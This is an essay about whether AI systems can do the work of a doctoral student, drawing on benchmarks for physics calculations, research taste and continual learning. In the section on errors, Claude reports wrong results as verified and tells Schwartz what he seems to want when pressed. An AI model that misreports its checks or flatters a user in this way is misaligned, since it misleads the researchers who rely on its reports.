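Chandra and colleagues' set of 50 unpublished physics calculations covers many more topics. GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the final answers right, including several that first looked wrong because the human solutions contained errors. At least for calculations of this type, the model is now more reliable than some of the experts who wrote the questions.

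These problems typically take a day or less, however, while Schwartz allowed three to five months for his. Someone had also written each question so that it had one right answer. The result is strong evidence that AI can do the calculations within a student's project, but much weaker evidence that it could keep working out what to calculate next for a year.

A well-specified problem can still be very hard. Suppose a company wants to connect a set of towns with as little cable as possible. The network that uses the least cable is called a minimum spanning tree. Computer scientists had spent decades looking for a method of finding it that makes no random choices and whose running time grows only in proportion to the size of the input. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published one in November 2026. They wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", using GPT-6.2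 Astra, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). They mainly verified, simplified and clarified the work.

In a theory group, a student or postdoc might have spent months looking for those ideas while a senior colleague checked the attempts. Here the AI searched and all three people checked its work, which they could do because a proof contains everything a reader needs to judge it. Mathematics and computer science have many open problems like this, with an exact statement and no known answer, so they offer AI far more student-level work than Schwartz's scale would suggest.

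### Everyday research tasks

Most research tasks are less tidy than these. OpenAI's November report on its own researchers contains a rare estimate of how often AI succeeds at the tasks they give it. In October 2026, its agents completed without any help 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. They succeeded 79 per cent of the time when monitoring the training of AI models, but only 25 per cent of the time when writing the code that runs finished models for users.

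The average is a poor guide to other laboratories, where a different mix of tasks could put it anywhere between those figures or beyond them. Researchers also choose which tasks to hand over, so the success rate on all their work would be lower if they mostly choose tasks they expect AI to manage, and higher if they keep the easy ones for themselves. The tasks also come from AI research, where an agent can do nearly everything on a computer.

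The doubling in seven months is impressive, but more than half of attempts still fail, and someone has to notice the failures. This matters less if the failures are easy to notice.

Suppose each of the 102 tasks in Schwartz's plan independently had the same probability *p* of success. Without checks, the probability of getting them all right would be *p*^102. With a perfect check and up to three attempts at each task, it would be (1 − (1 − *p*)^3)^102.

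| Success rate on each task | All 102 right, no checks | All 102 right, perfect check and three attempts |
|---|---:|---:|
| 90% | 0.002% | 90% |
| 95% | 0.5% | 99% |
| 99% | 36% | over 99.9% |

With a perfect check, an AI that fails one task in ten is more likely to finish the project correctly than an unchecked AI that fails one in a hundred. The odds are worse in real projects, because no check is perfect and an AI that lacks the right idea may fail three times in a row. But these calculations help to explain why AI has done so well where a program can test the answer. They also suggest why Schwartz had to work so hard in December, when he was checking the AI's work himself.

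### When nobody supplies the form of the answer

For some problems, a computer can test a proposed answer, but nothing in the problem suggests what form the answer takes. Suppose a student wants to know how clotting time depends on the amount of protein. If the supervisor says the relationship is a straight line, the student only has to measure its slope. Otherwise the student has to find out whether it is a line, a curve, a sudden jump or something that also depends on temperature. Physicists call an assumed form, such as the straight line here, an ansatz.

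*Unsatz* (2026) tested nine language models working without a graduate student. Each agent faced 80 artificial worlds from 20 subject areas and had to run experiments within a budget, then write a program that captured the law behind the results. GPT-6 Astra solved 48 worlds, Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38, and the other seven models solved between 17 and 24.

When the agents failed, they usually had enough data but had not found the law. In 268 of the 490 failed attempts, the correct law would have passed the final tests with its unknown numbers fitted to the experiments the agent had already run. Even when four agents repeated 18 of the worlds with every hidden quantity recorded for them, 55 of the 72 attempts failed.

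Some of the failures would be familiar to a PI. Agents often kept the version of a law that best fitted the data they already had, when they should have checked which one best predicted new data. A law with enough adjustable parameters can fit almost any data, so choosing this way favours complicated laws that are wrong.

We would need students' scores on the same worlds to know whether 48 out of 80 is good by human standards. It is good by the standards of older software. GPT-6 Astra solved 39 of the 64 worlds without randomness, while a set of conventional and neural-network methods solved 14 between them. Still, 48 out of 80 is far below the 49 out of 50 correct calculations. The two tests differ in many ways, but the evidence from the failed attempts points so directly to the missing ansatz that it probably explains part of the gap.

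AI can sometimes also find the form of an answer in real physics. Physicists had long assumed that a certain class of particle interactions had zero probability at the simplest level of approximation. Anthropic's *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026) describes how GPT-5.2 conjectured a formula for cases where the probability is not zero, and an unreleased OpenAI model then proved it. Physicists from several universities worked on the project with OpenAI. Schwartz wrote in March that people still had to point the models towards an interesting problem in projects of this sort.

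### Robin and protein design

In biology, checking an answer usually requires an experiment. Proteins that bind tightly to a chosen target are a common starting point for drugs, and a specialist has typically needed weeks or months to design one. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) reports that Claude succeeded in designing one for 14 of 15 targets. Between 22 and 35 per cent of its individual designs worked in laboratory tests, compared with 10 to 15 per cent in a typical project. The goal was as clear as in the physics calculations, since a protein either binds to the target or does not.

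Robin, a system of several AI agents from the research organisation FutureHouse, did more of a student's job. For its best-known result, which Schwartz summarises in the BootLoops paper, Robin searched the literature, proposed hypotheses, designed experiments, analysed the data and suggested a drug for dry macular degeneration, an eye disease that damages central vision. Laboratory experiments then supported the suggestion. People chose the disease and carried out the experiments.

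This division of labour fits Amodei's picture of an AI that tells students which experiments to run. But Robin's result is one early-stage drug candidate, and a positive laboratory test doesn't show that a drug helps patients. Schwartz has complained that the successes of autonomous research systems seem "a bit forced", because their developers run hundreds or thousands of trials and call the best one interesting. He was writing about such systems in general, including a later one from FutureHouse. To judge whether the complaint applies to Robin, one would need to know how often its suggestions fail.

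For the clotting project, the evidence suggests that AI could already do most of the calculations and coding once the PI and the student had settled the question and the method. They could check its work by testing the code on made-up data with a known answer before using it on real data, a precaution Schwartz includes in BootLoops. The student would make up measurements in which the protein slows clotting by 12 per cent, then see whether the AI's code reported 12 per cent. This would catch many coding errors, but it would not reveal that Monday's blood had been kept at the wrong temperature over the weekend unless someone had thought to include that problem in the made-up data.

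## Whether AI has research judgment

Before anyone can include the effects of badly stored blood in the made-up data, they have to suspect that storage could be a problem. Such suspicions are part of research-grade judgment, which is harder to test than calculation because there is no answer sheet, though it is easier to test in parts.

| Part of judgment | In the clotting project | What would show the judgment was right |
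|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Studying this protein instead of a dozen others | Other scientists find the answer important or useful |
| Predicting which approach will work | Expecting the method to fail on frozen samples | The result when someone tries it |
| Noticing a wrong result | Doubting Monday's measurements | A repeat with properly stored blood |
| Knowing when to stop | Giving up after three experiments with no effect | Further work would not have changed the conclusion |

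### Ninety-two pairs of proposals

Many questions in AI safety, the study of how to prevent harm from AI systems, have answers that a program can't check. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI models could predict which research proposals experienced people in this field would prefer. They turned 93 proposals for a fellowship at Anthropic into 45 questions and had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 new proposals in response.

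Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four people scored each proposal, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals. In every pair, one researcher was strongly confident about both scores and had scored the proposals at least two points apart. A model gets a pair right if it picks the proposal the researcher scored higher.

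Claude Fable 5 did best, at 60 per cent. The other 18 models' scores could be explained by guessing. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers in the group would have agreed with 77 per cent of the labels.

Even the 60 per cent could be partly luck. On 92 independent pairs, a model that guessed would usually score between 40 and 60 per cent, and the best of 19 guessing models would typically reach about 60. The pairs are also not fully independent, because some proposals appear in as many as ten of them. However, Fable 5 scored only 48 per cent at low reasoning effort, and it improved by a similar amount with more effort when it scored proposals one at a time. Real ability would explain this pattern better than luck, though both sets of scores come from the same 92 pairs.

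In November, Sarah Wang reported a rerun with three newer models in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra, which came up with the main ideas for the minimum spanning tree method, scored below chance at predicting which proposal an expert would choose. The other two models scored near chance. Astra's score could again be bad luck, or the model could be consistently drawn to features that the researchers disliked.

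Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, had a similar impression of the model, which he describes as having "very high intelligence" and "very low wisdom" in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). He was mostly complaining that it misunderstands what users want, which is a different failing from choosing poor research questions. But Schwartz's forecast for March 2027 seems to require judgment to improve automatically with each new model, and the rerun is a reason to doubt that it will.

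Some of the models' mistakes look fixable. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, despite instructions not to focus on this. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same one. That is about three more correct pairs, which is only weak evidence that hiding the question helps.

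### What agreement with experts measures

Before any discussion, the researchers' preferences between proposals matched 53 per cent of the time, which is close to chance. Agreement rose to 68 per cent when Baig and colleagues counted only strongly confident judgments made after discussion, and rose further when they also required a two-point gap in the scores. The 77 per cent therefore describes pairs that people found unusually easy to agree on.

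Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions to find out why people disagreed. In 17 per cent of cases, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9 per cent one didn't know about relevant earlier work. An AI might avoid both problems. But more reading would not necessarily settle the 23 per cent of disagreements that came from different expectations about how experiments would turn out, or the 21 per cent that came from different views of how much importance, novelty and feasibility should count.

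Nobody carried out the 135 proposals, so the test can't show whose preferences were right. An AI with better judgment than all ten researchers would lose a mark whenever it correctly disagreed with them. The researchers were also fairly junior, with about as many years of experience as doctoral students and postdocs, so the comparison is reasonable for PhD-level labour but could understate the gap between AI and a good PI.

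On LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post, a reader of the post about *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor Fable 5 had a fair chance. The reader estimated that people spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion, while Fable 5 wrote little reasoning and could not search the web. Both scores might rise with more time and better tools, and it's hard to guess which would rise more.

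AI safety also differs from basic science. The value of a safety proposal may depend on what AI systems will be like in a few years, which nobody knows yet. The experiments mostly run on computers and have to fit into four months. In biology, a good judge of proposals also has to know which reagents are unreliable and how long it takes to find donors. *TASTE* is therefore good evidence that AI can solve hard problems without sharing experts' research preferences, but weak evidence about how well it would choose experiments on blood.

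### Predicting what will work

Choosing the right projects before spending any money matters more when an AI can run them by itself. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn that agents without a reliable filter for bad methods "risk scaling flawed methodology". They built a test from 1,099 real research proposals, in which a model judges whether each method is sound before anyone runs it. These proposals are closer to real research than ones written by an AI, but most of the labels come from reviewers' comments, which are opinions.

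Citations are another possible standard, and they don't require a panel of experts. Mahajan, Yilin and yix (2025), in *TastyBench*, asked whether models could predict how quickly a paper would gain citations. If *C* is a paper's total number of citations at time *t*, its citation velocity is

*V*(*t*) = d*C*/d*t*.

Mahajan and colleagues fitted a straight line to each paper's citations over time and ranked the papers by slope. Models close to the best then available did poorly. The researchers suspect, with good reason, that the measure is partly responsible. A paper can attract citations because its topic is fashionable or it offers a handy dataset. Hao and colleagues found that papers using AI received far more citations while covering a narrower range of topics.

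Experimental results would be a better standard, but they are expensive to collect in the natural sciences. Many biology tests avoid this expense by asking for facts. Liu, Ho and colleagues complain in *LifeSciBench* that most biology benchmarks ask narrow factual questions, while real research is often ambiguous. To replace those questions, they wrote 750 tasks that are closer to real research.

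Protein design offers some evidence from real experiments. At the success rates Anthropic reported, a laboratory would need to test three to five of Claude's designs to find one that worked, instead of seven to ten. This is a limited kind of judgment, because people had already decided that binding was worth pursuing, and Claude only had to predict which molecules would bind.

AI is also starting to choose leads in less clearly defined problems. OpenAI's *Using thousands of AI agents to uncover new leads in biological data* (2026) describes a project with the company PerturbAI and the institute Scripps Research. Thousands of agents searched data from millions of brain cells in parallel for connections that scientists might follow up. To show that the agents have good judgment, the scientists would need to test the agents' leads alongside leads a postdoc had picked from the same data, without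 telling the experimenters which were which.

### Errors that Claude missed

In Schwartz's physics project, Claude failed to notice wrong results and reported them as verified. It also tended to stop checking after finding one error, so Schwartz had to tell it to check again until it found nothing new. Even then, it missed the error in the central formula.

Schwartz also noticed that if he pressed Claude on a point for long enough, it gave him the answer he seemed to want. A PI who keeps asking "are you sure?" may therefore be uncovering real errors or prompting the AI to invent them. A student can have the same weakness, but after a few months the PI learns how far to trust that student's claim to have checked something.

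Schwartz did this work a year ago, and newer models make fewer mistakes in calculations like these. GPT-6 Astra's answers exposed errors in physicists' own solutions, but people found those errors by comparing two answers, so this is only weak evidence that the model notices errors.

In more recent tests, models still stop at the wrong time. Some agents in *Unsatz* stopped too early, settling for a law without testing it on new data. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, by contrast, GPT-6 Astra could have saved $13,200 by giving up on each of its 66 failed attempts after $100 instead of $300. An overcautious model would also have abandoned some attempts that were about to succeed, so the saving depends on how well the model could tell which attempts would fail.

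### Who supplies the ideas now

OpenAI's study of 1,819 academic scientists gives some idea of how people and AI currently share the work of choosing what to research. OpenAI sorted the scientists' messages automatically, and Liao and colleagues report that 68 per cent of the scientists used ChatGPT to develop research ideas. *科学家拿AI干什么？OpenAI新报告揭秘*, a Chinese news report on the study by Sun Xiaowen (2026), breaks down the messages about ideas. In about 35 per cent of them, the scientist brought a specific problem for ChatGPT to help with. In another 36 per cent, the scientist asked it to improve an idea they already had, and in 23 per cent they asked it to propose a research question. The remaining 6 per cent did not fit any category.

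People supplied the starting point about three times as often as they asked AI for one. Liao and colleagues found that this varied with the stage of the work. Scientists often asked AI what to investigate while they were exploring broad directions, but once they were developing a particular question, they usually supplied it themselves and asked AI to refine or evaluate it. AI already takes part in choosing questions, but mostly early on, when scientists can easily change direction.

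Scientists asked ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its output after 38 per cent of requests for help with writing and communication, and after 34 per cent of requests for research software or for analysis of evidence and theory. These rates are a poor measure of mistakes because they include requests such as shortening a paragraph and miss errors that scientists fixed themselves. The survey that accompanied the study provides more direct evidence, as 45 per cent of respondents named the time needed to check and correct output as a difficulty, more than named any other.

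The respondents expected AI to help more with execution than with judgment. Of the 367 reasons they gave for expecting faster discovery, 52 per cent were about finishing tasks sooner and 23 per cent about finding more promising questions.

*58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026) reports two cautions that scientists gave to *Nature*. Chris Liao, one of the study's authors, said that nobody yet knows how many AI-generated ideas end up in finished papers. Elisabeth Bik, a scientific integrity consultant, worried that AI might steer people towards the same popular topics. If thousands of PIs ask the same model what to study, each could get a sensible answer while the field as a whole becomes less varied. A test that scores one choice at a time, such as *TASTE*, would not detect this.

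### Whether judgment can be trained

Schwartz calls language models "profoundly creative" but thinks they lack taste, which he compares to the sense that a carpenter develops over years of practice. If he is right, AI already produces plenty of ideas but lacks the judgment to choose among them.

Agrawal and colleagues expect people to go on providing that filter. They divide research into generating questions, generating ideas, designing solutions and testing them, and they multiply the productivity of the stages together:

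*ω* = *α* × *β* × *γ* × *δ*.

If AI makes design ten times as productive but scientists start asking questions that are half as good, the total gain is fivefold instead of tenfold. Poor judgment about which questions to ask reduces the value of all the later stages, however fast they become.

Agrawal and colleagues define judgment as the ability to recognise the practical and ethical significance of a state of the world, which includes weighing conflicting aims, guessing at causes and drawing analogies. They think AI does best where it can learn patterns from large amounts of data, and that people keep their advantage where data are sparse. For example, a physicist trying to explain a single odd measurement lacks the many known examples that a biologist can use to work out how a protein folds.

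This is a reasonable account of where AI has helped so far, but Agrawal and colleagues assume that judgment will remain hard for AI without trying to prove it. They are considering about the next ten years and allow that AI could eventually acquire judgment.

People learn research judgment by working on problems and seeing what happens, and perhaps AI can do the same with far more examples. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) tried this in *AI can learn scientific taste*. They collected 700,000 pairs of papers, each with one highly cited paper and one that was cited less. They trained one model, a "Scientific Judge", to identify the more cited paper in each pair, then used its scores as the reward for training another model to propose research ideas. *Today's Overview* (2026), a digest of AI research, reports that the judge predicted papers' impact better than GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. It also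 worked on papers from later years and from fields it had not trained on.

After that result, it is hard to argue that taste can't be trained. But the model learned to predict citations, and a model rewarded for predicted citations may learn to propose fashionable work, as Bik fears. Agrawal and colleagues' argument also still holds in a modified form. Mathematics has few examples of any particular breakthrough, yet AI has made great progress there because a computer can check each attempt, so feedback may matter more than data. An AI can practise proofs millions of times, but it may take ten years to find out whether a question in biology was worth asking.

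*TASTE* gives a small example of how training can go wrong when feedback is scarce. When Baig and colleagues showed models some of the researchers' earlier preferences, some models scored higher and others lower. The models' explanations suggest that they often looked for the techniques a particular researcher liked. That could help an AI imitate a PI, but it wouldn't help the PI find out that a favourite technique doesn't work.

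Laboratories have a better source of feedback in their own records, which include failed experiments that never led to a paper. A student learns from perhaps a few dozen such failures. An AI trained on the records of a thousand laboratories could learn from far more, if the laboratories shared their records and had written down why they gave up on each experiment.

### When cheap trials replace judgment

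A laboratory with poor judgment can still make discoveries by trying more ideas. Suppose that 5 per cent of its ideas are good and that a trial always shows whether an idea is good. If each trial costs *t* and a share *p* of the ideas tried are good, the average cost of a success is *t*/*p*. A laboratory that chooses ideas at random needs an average of 20 trials per success, while one that chooses a good idea 25 per cent of the time needs 4.

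| | Trials per success | Cost at $50 a trial | Cost at $50,000 a trial |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Blind choice | 20 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Right 25% of the time | 4 | $200 | $200,000 |
| Value of the judgment | 16 | $800 | $800,000 |

At $50 a trial, good judgment might cost more than it saves. If the PI read 20 ideas for each one the laboratory tried and spent ten minutes on each, finding a success would take more than 13 hours of reading. That reading would cost about $2,200 at $167 an hour, so trying every idea would be cheaper. The PI's reading saves money only when a trial costs more than about $140.

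Scores on *TASTE* can be converted to the same terms with a few assumptions. Suppose a chooser gives every idea a score, the scores of good and bad ideas follow bell curves of equal width, and the laboratory tries the top 5 per cent. If the chooser picks the good idea over the bad one 77 per cent of the time, about 24 per cent of the ideas tried will be good, and the laboratory will need about 4 trials per success. At 60 per cent, a little under 10 per cent will be good, and it will need 10 or 11 trials.

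On these assumptions, even an AI with weak judgment would nearly halve the number of trials, and it could read the ideas at almost no cost. If each trial cost $50, the better chooser would save only about a further $300 per success, and few PIs would pay much for that. At $50,000 a trial, it would save about $300,000. These figures assume the experts' preferences are correct, so their judgment could actually be worth much less.

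Many trials in theoretical physics are cheap enough to run without first judging which ideas are most promising. GPT-6 Astra averaged $26.91 per *FrontierPhysics* task, so 20 attempts would cost $538. A month of an OHSU student's time costs about $4,800 before materials, so if each idea about clotting took a month to test, 16 extra trials would cost $77,000 and take more than a year of work. Choosing well also matters more as the number of untested ideas grows. In a survey by Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science: Early Insights*, scientists already reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses.

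Real trials also produce wrong results. Suppose 1 in 20 bad ideas passes a test by mistake. If a laboratory chooses 400 ideas blindly and 20 of them are good, it will get 20 real successes and 19 false ones. If 25 per cent of its choices are good, the same number of trials will produce 100 real successes and 15 false ones. Cheap trials can therefore replace good choices only if a person or program can tell real successes from false ones. A strict numerical check like the one in BootLoops does this at almost no cost, but a false result like Monday's blood would pass an ordinary statistical test.

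A trial also can't show whether a question was worth asking. Repeating Claude's calculation for a hundred more forests would not have shown Schwartz that many ecologists would find the result unsurprising.

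## Whether a substitute must learn on the job

The ecologist James O'Dwyer could predict how other ecologists would receive Schwartz's result because he knew the field. Doctoral students also learn things that apply only to their own laboratory, few of which appear in papers.

In the clotting project, the student might learn that one of the two centrifuges runs warm, that a former student lost a winter to an antibody that sticks to the plastic tubes, and that the PI doesn't believe any effect until a second person has repeated the experiment. After five years, the student knows hundreds of such things, and some of them give the student reason to suspect Monday's blood.

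Most of this could be written down, but nobody has taken the trouble. Some of it is hard to put into words. Schwartz gives the example of an experimental physicist who reaches into a cramped vacuum chamber and tightens a steel flange by feel. Written instructions would help a beginner only a little.

A language model learns none of this by working in the laboratory. Its knowledge is in its parameters, or weights, the numbers that training adjusts. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, developers freeze these numbers when they release a model, so praising its work doesn't change them. Each new session starts from the same parameters, the user's prompt and any notes the software has stored. Today's models therefore lack continual learning, or lasting improvement from experience on the job.

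This could be expensive. If a PI spent 20 minutes of each working day telling an AI things that a fourth-year student would already know, it would take 77 hours a year, more than a weekly one-hour meeting with a student would. At $167 an hour, that would cost about $12,800, or 22 per cent of the cost of an OHSU student.

### Patel's saxophone

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, called the lack of continual learning "a huge huge problem" in a June 2025 essay for his Dwarkesh Podcast. He had spent more than 100 hours building tools that used language models to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help write essays. He rated the models' work five out of ten. His larger complaint was that he could not help them improve, whereas his human editors had become extremely good by noticing small things for themselves.

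Patel compares this to a saxophone teacher who sends each student away after one failed attempt and writes instructions for the next, who has never played either. Nobody learns to play, however many times the teacher revises the instructions. Patel predicted that if AI progress stopped in 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as well as a person does, in any white-collar work.

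The analogy fits bench work better than desk work. An AI that analyses data already has the general skill, so instructing it is more like telling a professional saxophonist that the hall echoes. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to Patel's essay that something other than learning on the job was limiting AI on most useful tasks. He also thought that AI's disadvantage was a matter of degree. Models are worse than people at judging their own work and learn less from each experience, but they are improving at both.

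Patel restated his case in 2026 in Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. He now took seriously the possibility that a model could hold six months of experience in one very long session. But he argued the experience would be wasted unless it got back into the model's parameters. He compared the model to a "genius grad student who has never been allowed to take an internship".

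He also explained why more training of the present kind might not be enough. Developers improve a model at coding by having a thousand copies attempt the same task in identical simulations. Nobody can rerun an election, a court case or a season of experiments on donated blood a thousand times. A model would have to learn from a few examples, but Patel estimates that during training models learn about a millionth as much from each example as people do.

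### Lambert's and Amodei's replies

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, answered Patel's first essay later in 2025. He thinks Patel wants AI to resemble people more closely than it needs to, and calls continual learning "a systems problem rather than a learning problem". He argues that models already pick up context quickly, but hardly anyone has given one all the records of their job. He had not tried it himself, although everything on Interconnects came to an estimated 500,000 tokens and would have fitted in an existing model's context. He expected software to manage such context better in 2026, and the result to feel like rapid adaptation by 2027.

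Lambert's reply is more convincing for a newsletter than for a laboratory, because a newsletter's records are already text. A PI following his advice would first have to get people to write down what they know about the centrifuge. Lambert himself says that novel biological research still requires models to learn new skills in training, because the internet has no large collection of examples.

Amodei has been more hopeful about continual learning itself. In August 2025 he said Anthropic had some evidence that the problem "is not as difficult as it seems", Transformer reports. In a February 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he told Patel that AI might not even need it. He argued that training gives a model much broader knowledge than any person has, and that reading within a session works like learning on the job, though "a little weaker and a little short term". He still saw a good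 chance of solving continual learning within one or two years. He gave roughly even odds that in one to three years AI would match a video editor with six months' experience.

As evidence, Amodei said that programmers who use Claude rarely complain that it hasn't worked at their company for a year. It learns most of what it needs by reading the code. Patel objected that code is a written record of the work, which few other jobs leave. Scientific fields differ in how much of their work is written down. A theory group's papers and programs are much like a company's code, while a biology laboratory's notebooks leave out a great deal.

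### Longer sessions

One way to give a model experience is to keep all of it in the context window, the text the model can consider at once. Several models can hold one to two million tokens. A laboratory that recorded 30,000 tokens a day would fill a million-token window in 33 working days and produce about 35 million tokens in five years.

Long contexts also use a lot of memory. Patel estimates that Llama 3 70B, an open model, uses 320 kilobytes per token. At that rate, a single session holding the five years of records would need 11 terabytes, although newer designs can store context more compactly. In training, the same model keeps only about 0.075 bits per token, roughly 35 million times less. Patel sees this compression as an advantage because it forces a learner to keep the general lesson and drop the details.

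Users also report that models use very long texts less well than shorter ones. Amodei suggests that this happens when developers train a model on shorter texts than it later has to read. He calls longer contexts an engineering problem, and if he is right, money and time should solve it.

### Written notes

An agent can also write notes to itself and look them up later. In Schwartz's physics project, Claude kept such notes in a tree of task files, with a summary for each stage. Schwartz found this enormously helpful because Claude worked better when it could look things up than when it had to remember them.

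However, Claude did not always use its notes when drafting the paper. Formulas in the draft often differed from those in the notes, and it kept leaving results out. Before each new section, Schwartz had to tell it to go through the task files one by one.

Claude also kept losing Schwartz's conventions. A convention in physics is a choice, such as a sign or a factor of two, that has to stay the same throughout a calculation. Where Schwartz's choices were unusual, Claude constantly went back to the textbook version, even after he had made it write his down, probably because the textbook version appeared many times in its training data and his appeared in one file. A laboratory's habits are mostly departures from the textbook, so an AI with this weakness would tend to forget the information that makes its notes worth keeping.

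Notes can also omit the reason for a decision. Patel describes how Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, undid an improvement the two of them had worked hard to find, because its summary of the session didn't include why they had made the change. A laboratory notebook can have the same gap if it records that the student switched tubes but doesn't mention the antibody.

### Changing the parameters

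Training a model further on new material changes the same parameters that hold its old knowledge, so the model can suddenly lose old abilities. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Mixing old material with the new reduces the damage. Developers can also freeze the original parameters and train a small set of extra ones, called an adapter. *Transformer* compares an adapter to sticky notes in a cookbook, which can correct a recipe but can't turn the book into a motorcycle repair manual.

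A laboratory also produces very little data to train on. A student might run a few dozen experiments in a month, each for a different reason. The coding company Cursor does update one of its models based on how people use it, but that model learns from more than 400 million requests a day, and it learns only which suggested edits people accept.

Patel's most developed suggestion for learning from so little is self-distillation. The model first works through a long session and builds up experience. The developer then trains a version without the session's records to make the same predictions as the version that has them. In symbols, training brings

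*p*(next word | task) closer to *p*(next word | task, session).

After a session with the clotting laboratory's records, the retrained model should treat Monday's blood as suspect without a reminder. The method suits research because nobody has to supply a correct answer. But it can pass on only what the model worked out during the session, so a wrong conclusion would also become part of the model's parameters.

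### Continual Learning Bench

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tested how much AI systems improve with experience. It used six sequences of related tasks, including forecasting disease outbreaks, finding free radio channels and playing poker. Snorkel AI, which helped to build the test, gives a total of 301 tasks on its leaderboard.

In one sequence, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database that has cryptic labels and lists some prices in cents and others in dollars. The agent can make up to 15 look-ups per question, and its score is the share it doesn't need. Halfway through, the database changes, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

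A clever model could score well without learning anything. Asawa and colleagues therefore ran each system once with its past experience and once with its memory wiped before every task. If *r* is the average score with experience, *r*₀ the score without it and *r*ₘ the highest possible score, then

gain = (*r* − *r*₀) / (*r*ₘ − *r*₀).

A system that scores 0.40 out of 1 without experience and 0.55 with it has a gain of 25 per cent, because it improved by 0.15 out of a possible 0.60. The best system's gain was about that large.

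| How the system remembers | Model | Gain | Cost |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Full history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| History with automatic summaries (Claude Code) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $38.60 |
| Retrieved notes (Mem0) | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| Full history | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| Full history | Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5% | $49.60 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $31.50 |
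| Updated playbook (ACE) | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14.30 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history works better than specialised memory systems. Their results support this for the playbook and mostly for the notepads, but Mem0 did as well as full history with the same model. Full history also had an advantage in this test because each sequence has at most 90 tasks, and keeping the full history of a doctorate would be much harder.

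The agents often settled on a wrong belief early and kept it despite contrary evidence. In an interview for Snorkel AI's *Benchtalks #3* (2026), Asawa said that some agents struggled to update even after being told that the database had changed. Agents did worst on the sequence most like science, which required finding a pattern across epidemiological studies full of misleading correlations. Experts had judged the pattern learnable, but no system found it, and scores stayed near zero with or without experience.

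These scores compare only AI systems, so they can't show how much a student would have improved on the same tasks. They also offer little support for Lambert's expectation that stronger models will adapt better, because Opus 4.7 gained less than the cheaper Sonnet 4.6, though the margins of error overlap.

### Progress since the benchmark

Newer models appear to keep better notes. Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5 on the benchmark's database questions, with a separate session for each question and files that the agent could keep between sessions. Data Science Dojo reports that Sonnet 4.6 wrote down its failures and guesses but rarely looked at them again. Opus 4.7 built a reference document but verified only 7 to 33 per cent of its answers. In its strongest runs, Fable 5 investigated its failures, verified answers to as many as 73 per cent of the questions, and turned its findings into rules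 that it used later. Anthropic also found that access to memory files improved Fable 5's play in the card game *Slay the Spire* three times as much as it improved Opus 4.8's.

The company was testing its own model, and a database gives quick, definite answers to check against. The tests are still the best evidence for Lambert's view, because the note-taking improved without any change in how models learn.

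Anthropic now offers a feature called "dreaming", which verifies and enriches an agent's memory between sessions. Patel uses the same word for a more speculative process in which a model would build simulations of its work, practise in them and change its parameters.

A start-up called Engram already trains adapters for individual teams. Its founders, Dan Biderman and Jessy Lin, argue in Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning* that knowledge about a team's people and priorities often isn't in any single document. They say a model trained on all of a team's records can use 100 tokens to answer a question for which the best general models would need 100,000, though this is a sales claim made to a venture capital firm. The method needs access to a model's parameters, so it is easiest with open models, and a laboratory might have to choose between the strongest AI and one trained on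 its own records. Biderman concedes that facts that change often are hard to train into a model.

Researchers are also making progress on changing parameters. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (November 2026) reports that an open model, given its own parameters and its graded answers, worked out why it was failing and edited the parameters directly, without further training. This made it 6.6 points more accurate on problems it had not seen. The result is striking, but an AI that replaced a student would have to make thousands of such changes over several years without one undoing another, and it would rarely have graded answers.

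Asawa expects notes and context to improve a lot through early 2027. He thinks methods that change a model's parameters will eventually do better, perhaps starting in 2027, but calls them much less mature.

### What happens when the student leaves

Each student improves individually and then leaves. In a laboratory with four students on five-year doctorates, one leaves about every 15 months. Releasing a new AI model improves every copy at once. Patel rated AI's work at five out of ten in June 2025 and about seven in February 2026, although it had learned nothing from him in between. But each new model starts with no more information about his podcast, or about a particular laboratory, than the previous one had.

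Notes would survive both kinds of change. A laboratory that had recorded why each former student gave up on an approach could give those records to every new model. Few laboratories now keep such good records of their failures. The AI would then resemble an excellent postdoc starting the job with very good handover notes.

For cheap AI, that may be enough. An AI that scores 5 on Jones's condition could lose half its useful output through ignorance of the laboratory and still score 2.5. The loss is more serious when ignorance leads to a bad experiment. If the AI proposed using frozen samples and nobody objected, the student could waste a month.

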